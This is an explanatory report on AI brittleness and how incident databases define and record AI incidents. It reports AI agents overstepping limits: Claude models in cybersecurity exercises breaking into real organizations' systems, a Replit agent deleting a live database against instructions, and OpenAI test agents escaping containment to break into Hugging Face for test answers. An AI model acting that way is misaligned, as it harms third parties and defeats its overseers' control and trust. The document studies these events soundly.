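Li and colleagues tested models from later in 2026. When the facts came over several messages, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, about 30% less than the 19.3 lost by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. These figures are not comparable with those from Laban and colleagues' original experiment, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points there. Grok 4.5 had the best score on single messages but not the smallest loss, so a developer can't use single-message scores to pick the model that loses the least.

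*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that letting models look up documents does not remove the loss either. The size of the loss depends on what the multi-turn score is compared with. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice assistants, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% over several turns, 81.6% on the same facts combined into one prompt, and 70.0% on the original wording.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions instead of simulated ones. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on patients' first questions to 59.0 on the next ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so some of the drop may not be brittleness. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points as GPT-4o, but its score on the next questions was still slightly higher than GPT-4o's on the first.

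### When the model has the wrong idea of its surroundings

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by operating software themselves, so a mistaken assumption can do more harm than a wrong answer. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of this kind. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

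*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes the first three incidents. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On that reading, the models behaved as intended for an exercise, and the people who set it up had misinformed the models.

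In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and called the behavior misaligned, meaning that the model did not act as its developers want. It cited biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

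The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of a real system in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays from one point in the incident, the model mentioned that the system might be real about 11% of the time with the original evidence and 88% of the time with stronger signs, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the target was live made it abandon its original plan every time.

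Another result resembles those of the experiments on long conversations. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when three of the model's own steps came in between.

"Brittle" describes only part of this. The conditions differed from those the exercise was designed for, but the models did not become less skilled. Anthropic's safety tests had not revealed the problem because none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. For Mythos 5, a false assumption was probably not the whole cause, since better evidence mostly failed to correct its behavior. A mistaken assumption explains more of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, that model correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the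 exercise, and in replays, clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict how they would act on real systems. Anthropic was also evaluating its own models, though it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access for an independent investigation.

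### A registry of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records, drawn from public reports, of events involving AI agents that were disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. For each record, the team coded what triggered the event, whether the agent itself acted, how independently it was working, what safeguards the sources mention, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered actual harm.

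| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Comparing rates of harm between types of system can mislead when their records come from different mixes of sources. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 8% of the records about assistants involve harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But reported vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

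The 92 failures without an attacker are the natural place to look for brittleness. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for. Tests built around attacks can't reveal such failures. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, for example, depend on instructions that an attacker planted.

However, the registry can seldom establish that brittleness was the cause. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not report whether any safeguards worked. An agent may have met conditions that its safeguards did not cover, or it may have had no safeguards, and these problems need different remedies. Kumar and colleagues record these cases as unknown because a report that mentions no safeguard does not show that there was none.

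## What counts as an AI incident

More than half of the records in Kumar and colleagues' registry are vulnerabilities or research demonstrations with no actual harm. Most of these would not count as incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a human-edited public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, because it has different inclusion rules. Anyone who uses such records to learn how often or why AI systems fail has to start with each collection's rules.

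### Three definitions

The AIID's editors published the current version of their rules, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), in October 2026. Under the guide, an event is an incident if it implicates an AI system and a source alleges that people, property or the environment suffered harm or narrowly escaped it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident by actual harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call something an incident if the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that countries can decide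 which incidents and hazards to cover.

The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", to decide which events companies must report to authorities. Under *Article 3*, as the European Commission presents it, this is an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
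- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define the word "incident" by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) fills some of the gaps for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The rules for those systems will apply in stages from December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

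| | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A specific event or traceable episode | An event, circumstance or series of events | An incident or malfunctioning |
| Evidence of harm | A documented allegation is enough | Actual harm | Actual harm |
| Harm narrowly avoided | Incident | Hazard | Not covered |
| Severity | More than ordinary friction | Any | Serious harm, or a breach of rights law |
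| Misuse | Included | Included | Only if reasonably foreseeable (draft guidance) |

Only the AIID counts near harm as an incident. It includes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and would not count at all under the EU's. It also accepts allegations that no court or investigator has confirmed, which its editors mark with words such as "reportedly".

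The OECD's definition covers harm from building an AI system. For example, training a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before anyone uses it. The AIID would probably exclude this case, since collecting data to train an AI system does not by itself count as an incident there.

Almost everything that meets the EU's definition also meets the OECD's, since most of the EU's clauses are stricter versions of the same harms. The exception is that the OECD counts a breach of rights as a *serious* incident only if the breach is serious, while the text of the AI Act counts any breach. The Commission's draft mostly removes this difference by counting only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale.

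A high threshold can exclude events that experts consider important. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer and that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under EU law but warn that future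 events may not be. The break-in is clearly an incident under the AIID's rules because the agents gained unauthorized access to a real company's systems.

### The AIID's working tests

A one-sentence definition leaves editors with a lot to decide, so Atherton and McGregor give them five questions. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

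The first question excludes forecasts, general criticism of a product and failures that occur only in testing. None of the experiments on ImageNet or chest X-rays described earlier would qualify as incidents, however large the drop in accuracy.

Editors judge cause with a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event is out of scope, as when a company's AI project leaks employees' data because of ordinary mistakes in access control. An event can be in scope even if the AI system was not the main cause.

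The but-for test depends on what one imagines in the system's place. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless taxi, too late for anyone to brake. Removing the taxi would prevent the collision, but replacing its software with a human driver would not. Under the guide, collisions involving automated driving systems are ordinarily incidents, so in practice editors don't ask whether a human driver would have done better. This is sensible when collecting reports, because at first nobody may know whether a person could have stopped in time. But it means the database can include crashes in which the software made no mistake.

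The European Commission's draft has its own but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the *incident or malfunction*. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so a taxi that drove faultlessly would not count. This test suits a study of brittleness better, but it is harder to apply from outside the company. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that sometimes nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise, even with full access to the system, because logs can be incomplete or lost.

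The harm must also be more than an inconvenience. An unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify, but a user's annoyance does not. A service outage, even one that thousands of people report, counts only if it has a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

Near harm means the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented it. For example, a scammer clones the voice of a victim's relative, and a bank employee stops the transfer.

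Events that fail these tests may still enter the database as *issues*. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected, such as a security flaw that no attacker has used. Paeth and colleagues say issues are often "incidents waiting to happen" and planned to align them with the OECD's hazards. The two categories don't match exactly, because the OECD's hazards also include near misses, which the AIID counts as incidents.

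A *variant* is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Two crashes of the same car model are not variants if one car braked for no reason and the other misread a stop sign.

### Hard cases

If a factory robot starts swinging its arm dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the AIID counts the event as near harm. If the robot instead detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the AIID usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. The OECD's definition of a hazard doesn't distinguish between the two events, so both could qualify. Neither is a serious incident under the EU's definition, because nobody was hurt.

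The robot's control software may have failed equally badly in both cases. Of two equally brittle robots, the one with better safeguards will appear in the AIID less often. This makes sense for a record of harm, but it means a system's absence from the database is poor evidence that it copes well with unfamiliar conditions.

It is also unclear whether a person who prevents harm is a safeguard within the system or an outside intervention. According to the guide, an AI system may include its human operators, so a safety driver who grabs the wheel of a test car could count as part of the system working as designed or as an outsider who prevented a crash.

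Whether a chatbot's mistake becomes an incident can likewise depend on what people do. The AIID usually treats a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or an ordinary product error. If a chatbot invents a court decision, there is normally no incident if a lawyer notices while drafting, but there is one if the lawyer files the document with a court. The chatbot's mistake is the same in both cases, so a rise in such incidents could mean that chatbots had become less accurate, more lawyers were using them, or lawyers were checking less carefully. The OECD could count the unfiled draft as a hazard, but "could plausibly lead to" harm is a vague standard that might include a vast number of wrong answers.

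The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is difficult for a different reason. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Families fell into severe financial trouble, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. All three definitions can cover harm like this, but Paeth and colleagues explain that it has no clear beginning or end. It isn't clear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, and the damage to families continued after the accusations stopped. For an ongoing episode, the AIID currently uses the date of the first documented harm, which doesn't show how long the harm lasted.

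The scandal could also be counted as one incident or as one per family. The AIID has a single record for it. If each family had its own record, those records might have outnumbered all the others in the database, which held about 750 incidents in 2024. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows for one combined incident, and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. Paeth and colleagues' description fits bias better than brittleness, since nothing in it suggests that the algorithm failed because conditions had changed.

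Widely used products cause the same counting problem every day. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and one in a million causes someone a real loss. That makes 3,650 harmful answers a year, all from one system and perhaps for the same reason. The AIID can group such cases as variants, but editors may create separate incidents if grouping would hide differences in who was involved or where it happened. Sometimes they can't separate the cases because the sources describe them only as a group. For example, one record covers a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The number of incidents therefore doesn't show how many people were harmed, or even how many times a system failed.

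Repetition might lead AIID editors to combine cases, whereas under the EU's draft it can make them reportable. A single unfair rejection is unlikely to be a reportable breach of fundamental rights, but the same treatment of a whole group can be.

Some harm is visible only in statistics. Suppose a lender's software approves 50% of men and 40% of women with the same finances. If 1,000 women apply, it rejects 600 of them, compared with 500 at the men's rate, so about 100 women miss out on a loan because of the disparity, but nobody can tell which 100. If nothing else distinguishes the rejected women, each has a one-in-six chance of being among them. If we ask whether any one of the 600 would have received a loan but for the disparity, the answer is therefore "probably not". If we ask how many of the group would have, the answer is about 100.

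The AIID's 2026 guide allows a group to be the harmed party, as long as a source describes a particular use of the system and traceable decisions. It classifies a study that reports only a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident. Editors seem to have been more flexible in the past. Paeth and colleagues discuss an incident record about YouTube, which reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed. Such a record might not qualify under the 2026 guide, so comparisons between older and newer entries are less reliable.

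### Accidents, misuse and malfunctions in one catalogue

Aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database (AIID), separates events by severity. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them. In AI, "incident" covers both, along with deliberate harm such as a scammer's use of a cloned voice. Some researchers prefer the term "AI accident", but Paeth and colleagues note that this nominally excludes intentional harm.

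One reason to keep all these events together is that the AIID exists to make similar harm less likely, and scams can be repeated just as crashes can. Another is that the categories overlap. If an attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to hand over someone else's account, the attacker has misused the chatbot, the chatbot has failed at its task, and the company has given it unsafe permissions. Atherton and McGregor therefore treat misuse, failure and security as ways of analyzing an incident, not as separate kinds of record.

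The cause of an event is also often impossible to identify when the event first becomes public. If a catalogue were limited to malfunctions, its editors would have to determine the cause before they had collected the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object to narrow reporting laws for a similar reason, since reports are meant to reveal information that nobody outside the company has yet.

Because the term "incident" is so broad, classifying an event as one is little evidence that the system was brittle. A voice-cloning tool used in a scam can work exactly as designed, and a biased system can make the same errors from its first day in use. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing Goals, Methods, and Failures, a scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents in the AIID. The scheme is of little use when a system did harm without a technical failure. By 2024, editors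 had applied it to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. They also mark whether each cause is known or only possible, because public reports often leave out technical details.

The Commission's draft comes closest to singling out brittleness. It describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the provider's technical documentation states, and its examples of incidents and malfunctions include "significant drops in accuracy". But it excludes harm from wrong or unexpected use, when a brittle system is especially likely to fail. If the animal shelter's staff used their classifier outdoors against its instructions and its accuracy fell sharply, the drop would count only if the provider could reasonably have foreseen this use and the drop caused serious harm or a large-scale breach of rights.

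To attribute an incident to brittleness, an investigator would need to know the conditions in which the developers tested the system, how conditions differed at the time of the event, and whether that difference made the system perform worse. An event can meet any of the three definitions without anyone knowing this.

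## How incident catalogues are compiled

Whether a catalogue holds the evidence needed to attribute an incident to brittleness depends on who writes its records and what sources they use. At the AIID, human editors read published reports and summarize each event. At the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), language models sort the day's news and write the entries. Both catalogues covered an accident in April 2026, when floodwater swept an empty robotaxi into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

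### Two partnerships with similar names

The AIID started at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Sean McGregor, who represented one of its partner organizations, announced the database in *When AI Systems Fail* on November 18, 2020 (date from the Partnership on AI's *AI Incident Database* page). By March 2022, the database's funding had grown fivefold and it had formed its own organization, the Responsible AI Collaborative, according to an advertisement for the Collaborative's first staff (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). That July, *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) described the Collaborative as the new nonprofit behind the database. The Collaborative still runs the AIID.

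The Partnership on AI, which is part of the AIID's history, is separate from the Global Partnership on AI, whose members are governments. According to the OECD, the Global Partnership began in 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, it combined with the OECD, the organization behind AIM, to form what the OECD (2024) described as an integrated partnership of 44 countries.

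McGregor modeled the AIID on aviation's incident records and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each disclosed software security flaw a number everyone can use to refer to it. The AIID numbers its incidents in the same way. Many of its first records came from informal lists kept by researchers and others.

One purpose of the database was to help engineers anticipate rare cases. In incident 36, an image recognition system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. McGregor imagined an engineer who is building a self-driving car, finds this record and adds such pictures to the car's tests. Few people would think of that case unprompted. A single documented example is enough to suggest the test, so the database serves this purpose even if its coverage is patchy and its counts are unreliable.

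### From submission to record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its *About* page encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to store the source of each submission first, then create or update an incident record. The source, which the database calls a report, may be a news story, a court filing or a recall notice. The incident record is the database's own short account of the event, and one or more reports support it.

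In the first pass, editors enter the report's title, author, dates and web address, and save its full text. They strip out advertisements and menus but may not paraphrase the story. This lets later researchers check the original wording even if the page disappears.

Before creating an incident record, editors check whether the database already has one for the event. They look through the incident list and search for the names of companies, systems, places and court cases, including alternate spellings. If they find a record, they attach the new report to it, even if the report comes from a different outlet or covers a later lawsuit, recall or apology. If editors can't tell whether two reports describe the same event, they keep the new one and ask for a review.

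The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026), for example, concerns a Waymo car that ended up in a creek in San Antonio, and has at least three news reports attached. A television station in Austin covered Waymo's suspension of service in San Antonio, a local newspaper site covered the recall that followed, and the BBC covered the company's decision to pause service in five cities. The reports appeared weeks apart and concern different decisions, but all three trace back to the same accident.

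The BBC story also mentions other cars that got stuck on flooded roads. Under the guide, each could be a variant. Editors have to decide whether separate records would be useful.

In the second pass, editors write the record, starting with its date. They use the date of the event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use the date of the first harm, then the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. Two records with dates in the same month may therefore describe a crash that happened that month and a lawsuit over something that happened years earlier.

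The date of even a well-covered event can be uncertain. The Austin station's story places the accident on a Tuesday, but the AIID and *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) give April 20, which was a Monday. Atherton, who edited the AIID record, created it on June 18, 59 days after the accident, and included both reported dates in a note.

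The title should be in the past tense, name the system or company if the evidence allows, and state the harm. When a company admits an event, the guide recommends stating it as fact and using words such as "allegedly" only for disputed causes or harms. The title of the San Antonio record says the car "Reportedly" entered the flooded road, although Waymo had told regulators about it. The record predates the current guide by about three months.

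Incident descriptions usually run to about 500 characters. The San Antonio description, at about 440, covers the accident, Waymo's explanation, the absence of injuries and the recall of 3,791 automated driving systems. Only one sentence is about brittleness. Waymo told regulators that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but had continued at reduced speed. Editors can link to a company's account to regulators, but where nobody has to file one, they may have only what journalists could find out.

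Finally, editors list the system's developer, its deployer (whoever put it into use), the parties it harmed or nearly harmed, and the technology involved. They pair names with broader classes, so a search for automated driving systems finds Waymo's record and those of other companies. Waymo appears as developer, deployer and harmed party, presumably because it lost the car. The record also lists road users as harmed, though it contains no reports of injuries. The harmed-party field includes people who were nearly harmed, so researchers can't treat it as a list of victims.

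### How the AIID groups and merges records

Editors can put several events in one record. Waymo's second recall of 2026 followed events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. The AI Incident Database (2026) covers 13 of these events in a single record, dated April 11, when the earliest occurred. The guide also allows a record for a whole series alongside separate records for particular events in it, if each is useful on its own. Two careful editors could therefore create different numbers of records for the same 13 events.

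Editors also merge duplicate entries for companies and systems. Software suggests pairs with similar names, and an editor decides whether they are the same. According to the guide, a high similarity score may instead mean that the pair is a parent company and its subsidiary, or a company and its product. The editor chooses which entry to keep, the database moves all references to it, and the retired entry redirects there. Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. A merge can raise the number of incidents listed under a company even though no new incident has occurred.

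Few people do this work. As of July 2026, the database listed two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It credited Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person. Relying so much on one person probably makes the records more consistent, but it also means that coverage depends heavily on where that person looks. In 2022, Schwartz listed software to monitor for possible new incidents among the staff's first planned projects.

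### Adding harms and causes

An incident record describes what happened but does not classify it by type of harm or technical cause. Outside groups supply taxonomies to do this. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced the first in July 2021, eight months after the AI Incident Database launched. The database's *List of taxonomies* now has three, and each contributing group is responsible for its own.

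One classification system comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage, such as a wrecked car. People usually can't observe intangible harm directly, and may judge it differently in different cultures. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications in 2024. They report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between the people applying the labels but did not eliminate it. Intangible harm is particularly difficult to label because it may be impossible to know whether it happened or only might have.

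The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy is the most directly relevant to brittleness. Annotators record the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical causes of the failure, which they mark as known or only potential. For each answer, they copy the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. Other experts can then change a potential cause to a known one when new evidence appears.

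Waymo's statement to regulators about the San Antonio accident supports the claim that the car detected water and kept going. Under this approach, any explanation of why the software did this would be only potential, an informed guess rather than a finding, unless the company or an investigator supplied more evidence.

Long-running incidents are harder to label. Developers may update the system while it is causing harm, so early and late failures can have different causes. A single record then covers several versions of the software, even though road testing showed that evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

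The third taxonomy, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts incidents by area of risk, such as discrimination or misinformation. It also records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system was deployed.

### How AIM turns news into entries

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that language models have carried out since November 2024. As of September 2025, it had five steps:

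1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. AIM retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
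3. The models classify each article about the event in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the models first call an event an incident but label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country.
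5. The system compares the summary with existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with one of them.

The second step has to find a few relevant events among many irrelevant ones, which is the same difficulty that a disease detector has when used for screening. The OECD says AIM analyzes about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around 10. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 should be included, and the models find nine but wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. They would add about 10 wrong entries a day, slightly more than the nine correct ones. The OECD's description gives no error rate, so the real proportion of wrong entries could be much lower or higher.

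The vote among articles should remove some mistakes. If a model labels each article correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three articles and 94% with five. But articles about one event often repeat the same press release or agency story, so the model may make the same mistake on all of them. A vote among five versions of one story is therefore little more reliable than a single label. The vote also can't recover an event that the smaller model has already discarded.

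For the fifth step, AIM represents each summary as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It measures how close two lists $a$ and $b$ are by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the summaries are very similar. AIM finds the ten closest existing entries, then uses o3-mini to determine whether any of them belongs with the new event.

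The AIID's website also suggests related incidents by comparing text, but incidents described in similar words may have different causes. For the flooded Waymo car, it suggested a Pony.ai collision, a Cruise taxi that drove away from police and a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck. None of these incidents' titles mentions water. Readers can flag bad suggestions.

AIM collects articles about an event for four days after it first appears, which covers the peak of most news coverage. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Recalls, lawsuits and official findings usually take longer than four days and often contain the best evidence about the cause, so AIM is prone to separate that evidence from the original event.

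### What the live list contains

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* prints the model's reasoning beside each entry, which makes some mistakes easy to find. In one December 2026 entry, a scammer in Taiwan used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and the police stopped the payment. The harm was "narrowly averted" according to the model's reasoning, but the model still classified the event as an incident. It should be a hazard under the OECD's own definition, although the incident label matches the AIID's rule.

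On December 4, AIM created two entries about Bitcoin's price falling below $50,000. Both attributed the fall to fears that AI would break the cryptography protecting the currency, though one also mentioned quantum computing. The entries appear to describe the same sell-off, but the grouping step did not combine them.

Of the 17 newest AIM entries in early December, 11 were hazards. They included warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, Bill Gates, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. None of these warnings would have counted as an incident in the AIID. The sample is too small to estimate what share of AIM entries are such warnings, but it shows that an entry does not have to involve a failure, or even a particular AI system.

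The reasoning printed on the site also includes two categories missing from the published method, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The first covers updates and responses to earlier events. The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models, so the models may have applied different criteria to entries from different periods.

Even AIM's rate of growth is unclear. Its methodology page gives an average of around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The live list held about 19,660 entries in early December 2026, including some from before the current method. Thirty entries a day since November 2024 would alone have produced more than 22,000, so the average since then must be lower than 30 unless the OECD has removed or merged many entries.

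### One flood in two catalogues

AIM has at least two entries connected with the San Antonio accident. The OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis in U.S* (2026) covers the recall, and its *Waymo Suspends Driverless Car Services in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) covers the company's decision to stop service after more flooding. The recall came 22 days after the accident, well outside the four-day window.

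| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Records | One, with several reports | At least two |
| Main subject | The car in the water | The recall, then the suspensions |
| Date | April 20 | May 12 and May 22 |
| Injuries | None reported | At least one in the first entry, none in the second |
| Author | A human editor | A language model |

The injury appears to be a mistake. According to Navarro and Clayton, the car was empty and nobody was hurt, which matches the AIID record. The error could have come from one of the articles or from the model that summarized them. A researcher who counted injuries in AIM's summaries would include one that apparently never happened. The OECD warns that it does not verify the information independently.

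AIM processes events that are one to four days old, while the AIID took two months to create its record, so AIM is more useful to a government that wants to know what went wrong this week. The AIID is a better starting point for a researcher studying why the car entered the water, because it links to Waymo's recall filing.

The two catalogues can also create a single entry in different ways. The OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) covers the recall over construction zones, which the AIID covers in its record of 13 events. AIM has an entry because journalists wrote about the recall, while an AIID editor read the filing and decided that the events belonged in one record.

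### AIAAIC and the OECD's reporting framework

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is another general collection of public reports. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and because it includes algorithms and automation, a case need not involve a system that learned from data. This makes the collection broader but less suitable for studying brittleness. Paeth and colleagues say it uses similar reports to the AIID and AIM but different methods or tools. Narrower collections cover political deepfakes and lawsuits about AI.

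Records are hard to combine when catalogues describe events in different terms. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. AIM already fills in some of these criteria, such as the country, the industry and the people affected, from the news. The OECD is also developing a submission form based on the framework and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

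A shared form helps only if the information needed to complete it is available. In early December, only one of the 17 newest AIM entries recorded how independently the system operated, and none had a field for the conditions in which developers had tested the system. Court rulings and regulators' decisions may include such details more often than news stories do.

### How well people and models agree

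The MIT AI Incident Tracker starts from the AIID's reports and uses language models to classify each incident in five ways, including the severity of the harm. The *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used its results. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests whether models classify incidents as consistently as people do.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents, without using outside information. They rated the severity of ten types of harm in each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers, and the team compared the answers of eight language models with that set.

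For severity, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one reviewer chose level $i$ and the other chose level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if each reviewer had used each level as often as they actually did, but assigned the levels to cases at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one level.

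The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, not the percentage of cases on which reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 10 of 100 cases, but only four of those cases are the same. They agree on 88% of all cases, including 84 in which neither finds harm, but on only four of the 16 in which at least one does. Because harm is rare, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.33.

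A count of severe incidents may therefore depend a good deal on who rated them. The reviewers agreed more (kappa 0.56) on how the EU AI Act would rank each system's risk. On that question, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than would be expected by chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall. With the original instructions, both matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on severity, area of risk, who caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. The team then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions about the EU AI Act. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications. It gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

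The standard the models met is lower than it sounds, because the team compared the models with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently, and the consensus is always right. Both reviewers will be right in 64% of cases, and they will agree slightly more often than that because they sometimes make the same mistake. A model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the consensus 80% of the time. Comparing each reviewer's first answers with the consensus would have been fairer, though not perfectly fair, because the reviewers helped write the consensus.

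The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the final scores, which probably made those scores too high. The animal shelter's developers would make the same mistake if they used their test photographs to choose between methods. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves the score on some classifications by ten percentage points. The team calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one, with some incidents held back for checking.

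The tracker's causal questions can distinguish an intentional scam from an accident, but they do not cover the conditions under which a system was tested. Even if reviewers agreed on every answer, the answers would not show which incidents involved brittleness.

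## What incident counts can and cannot show

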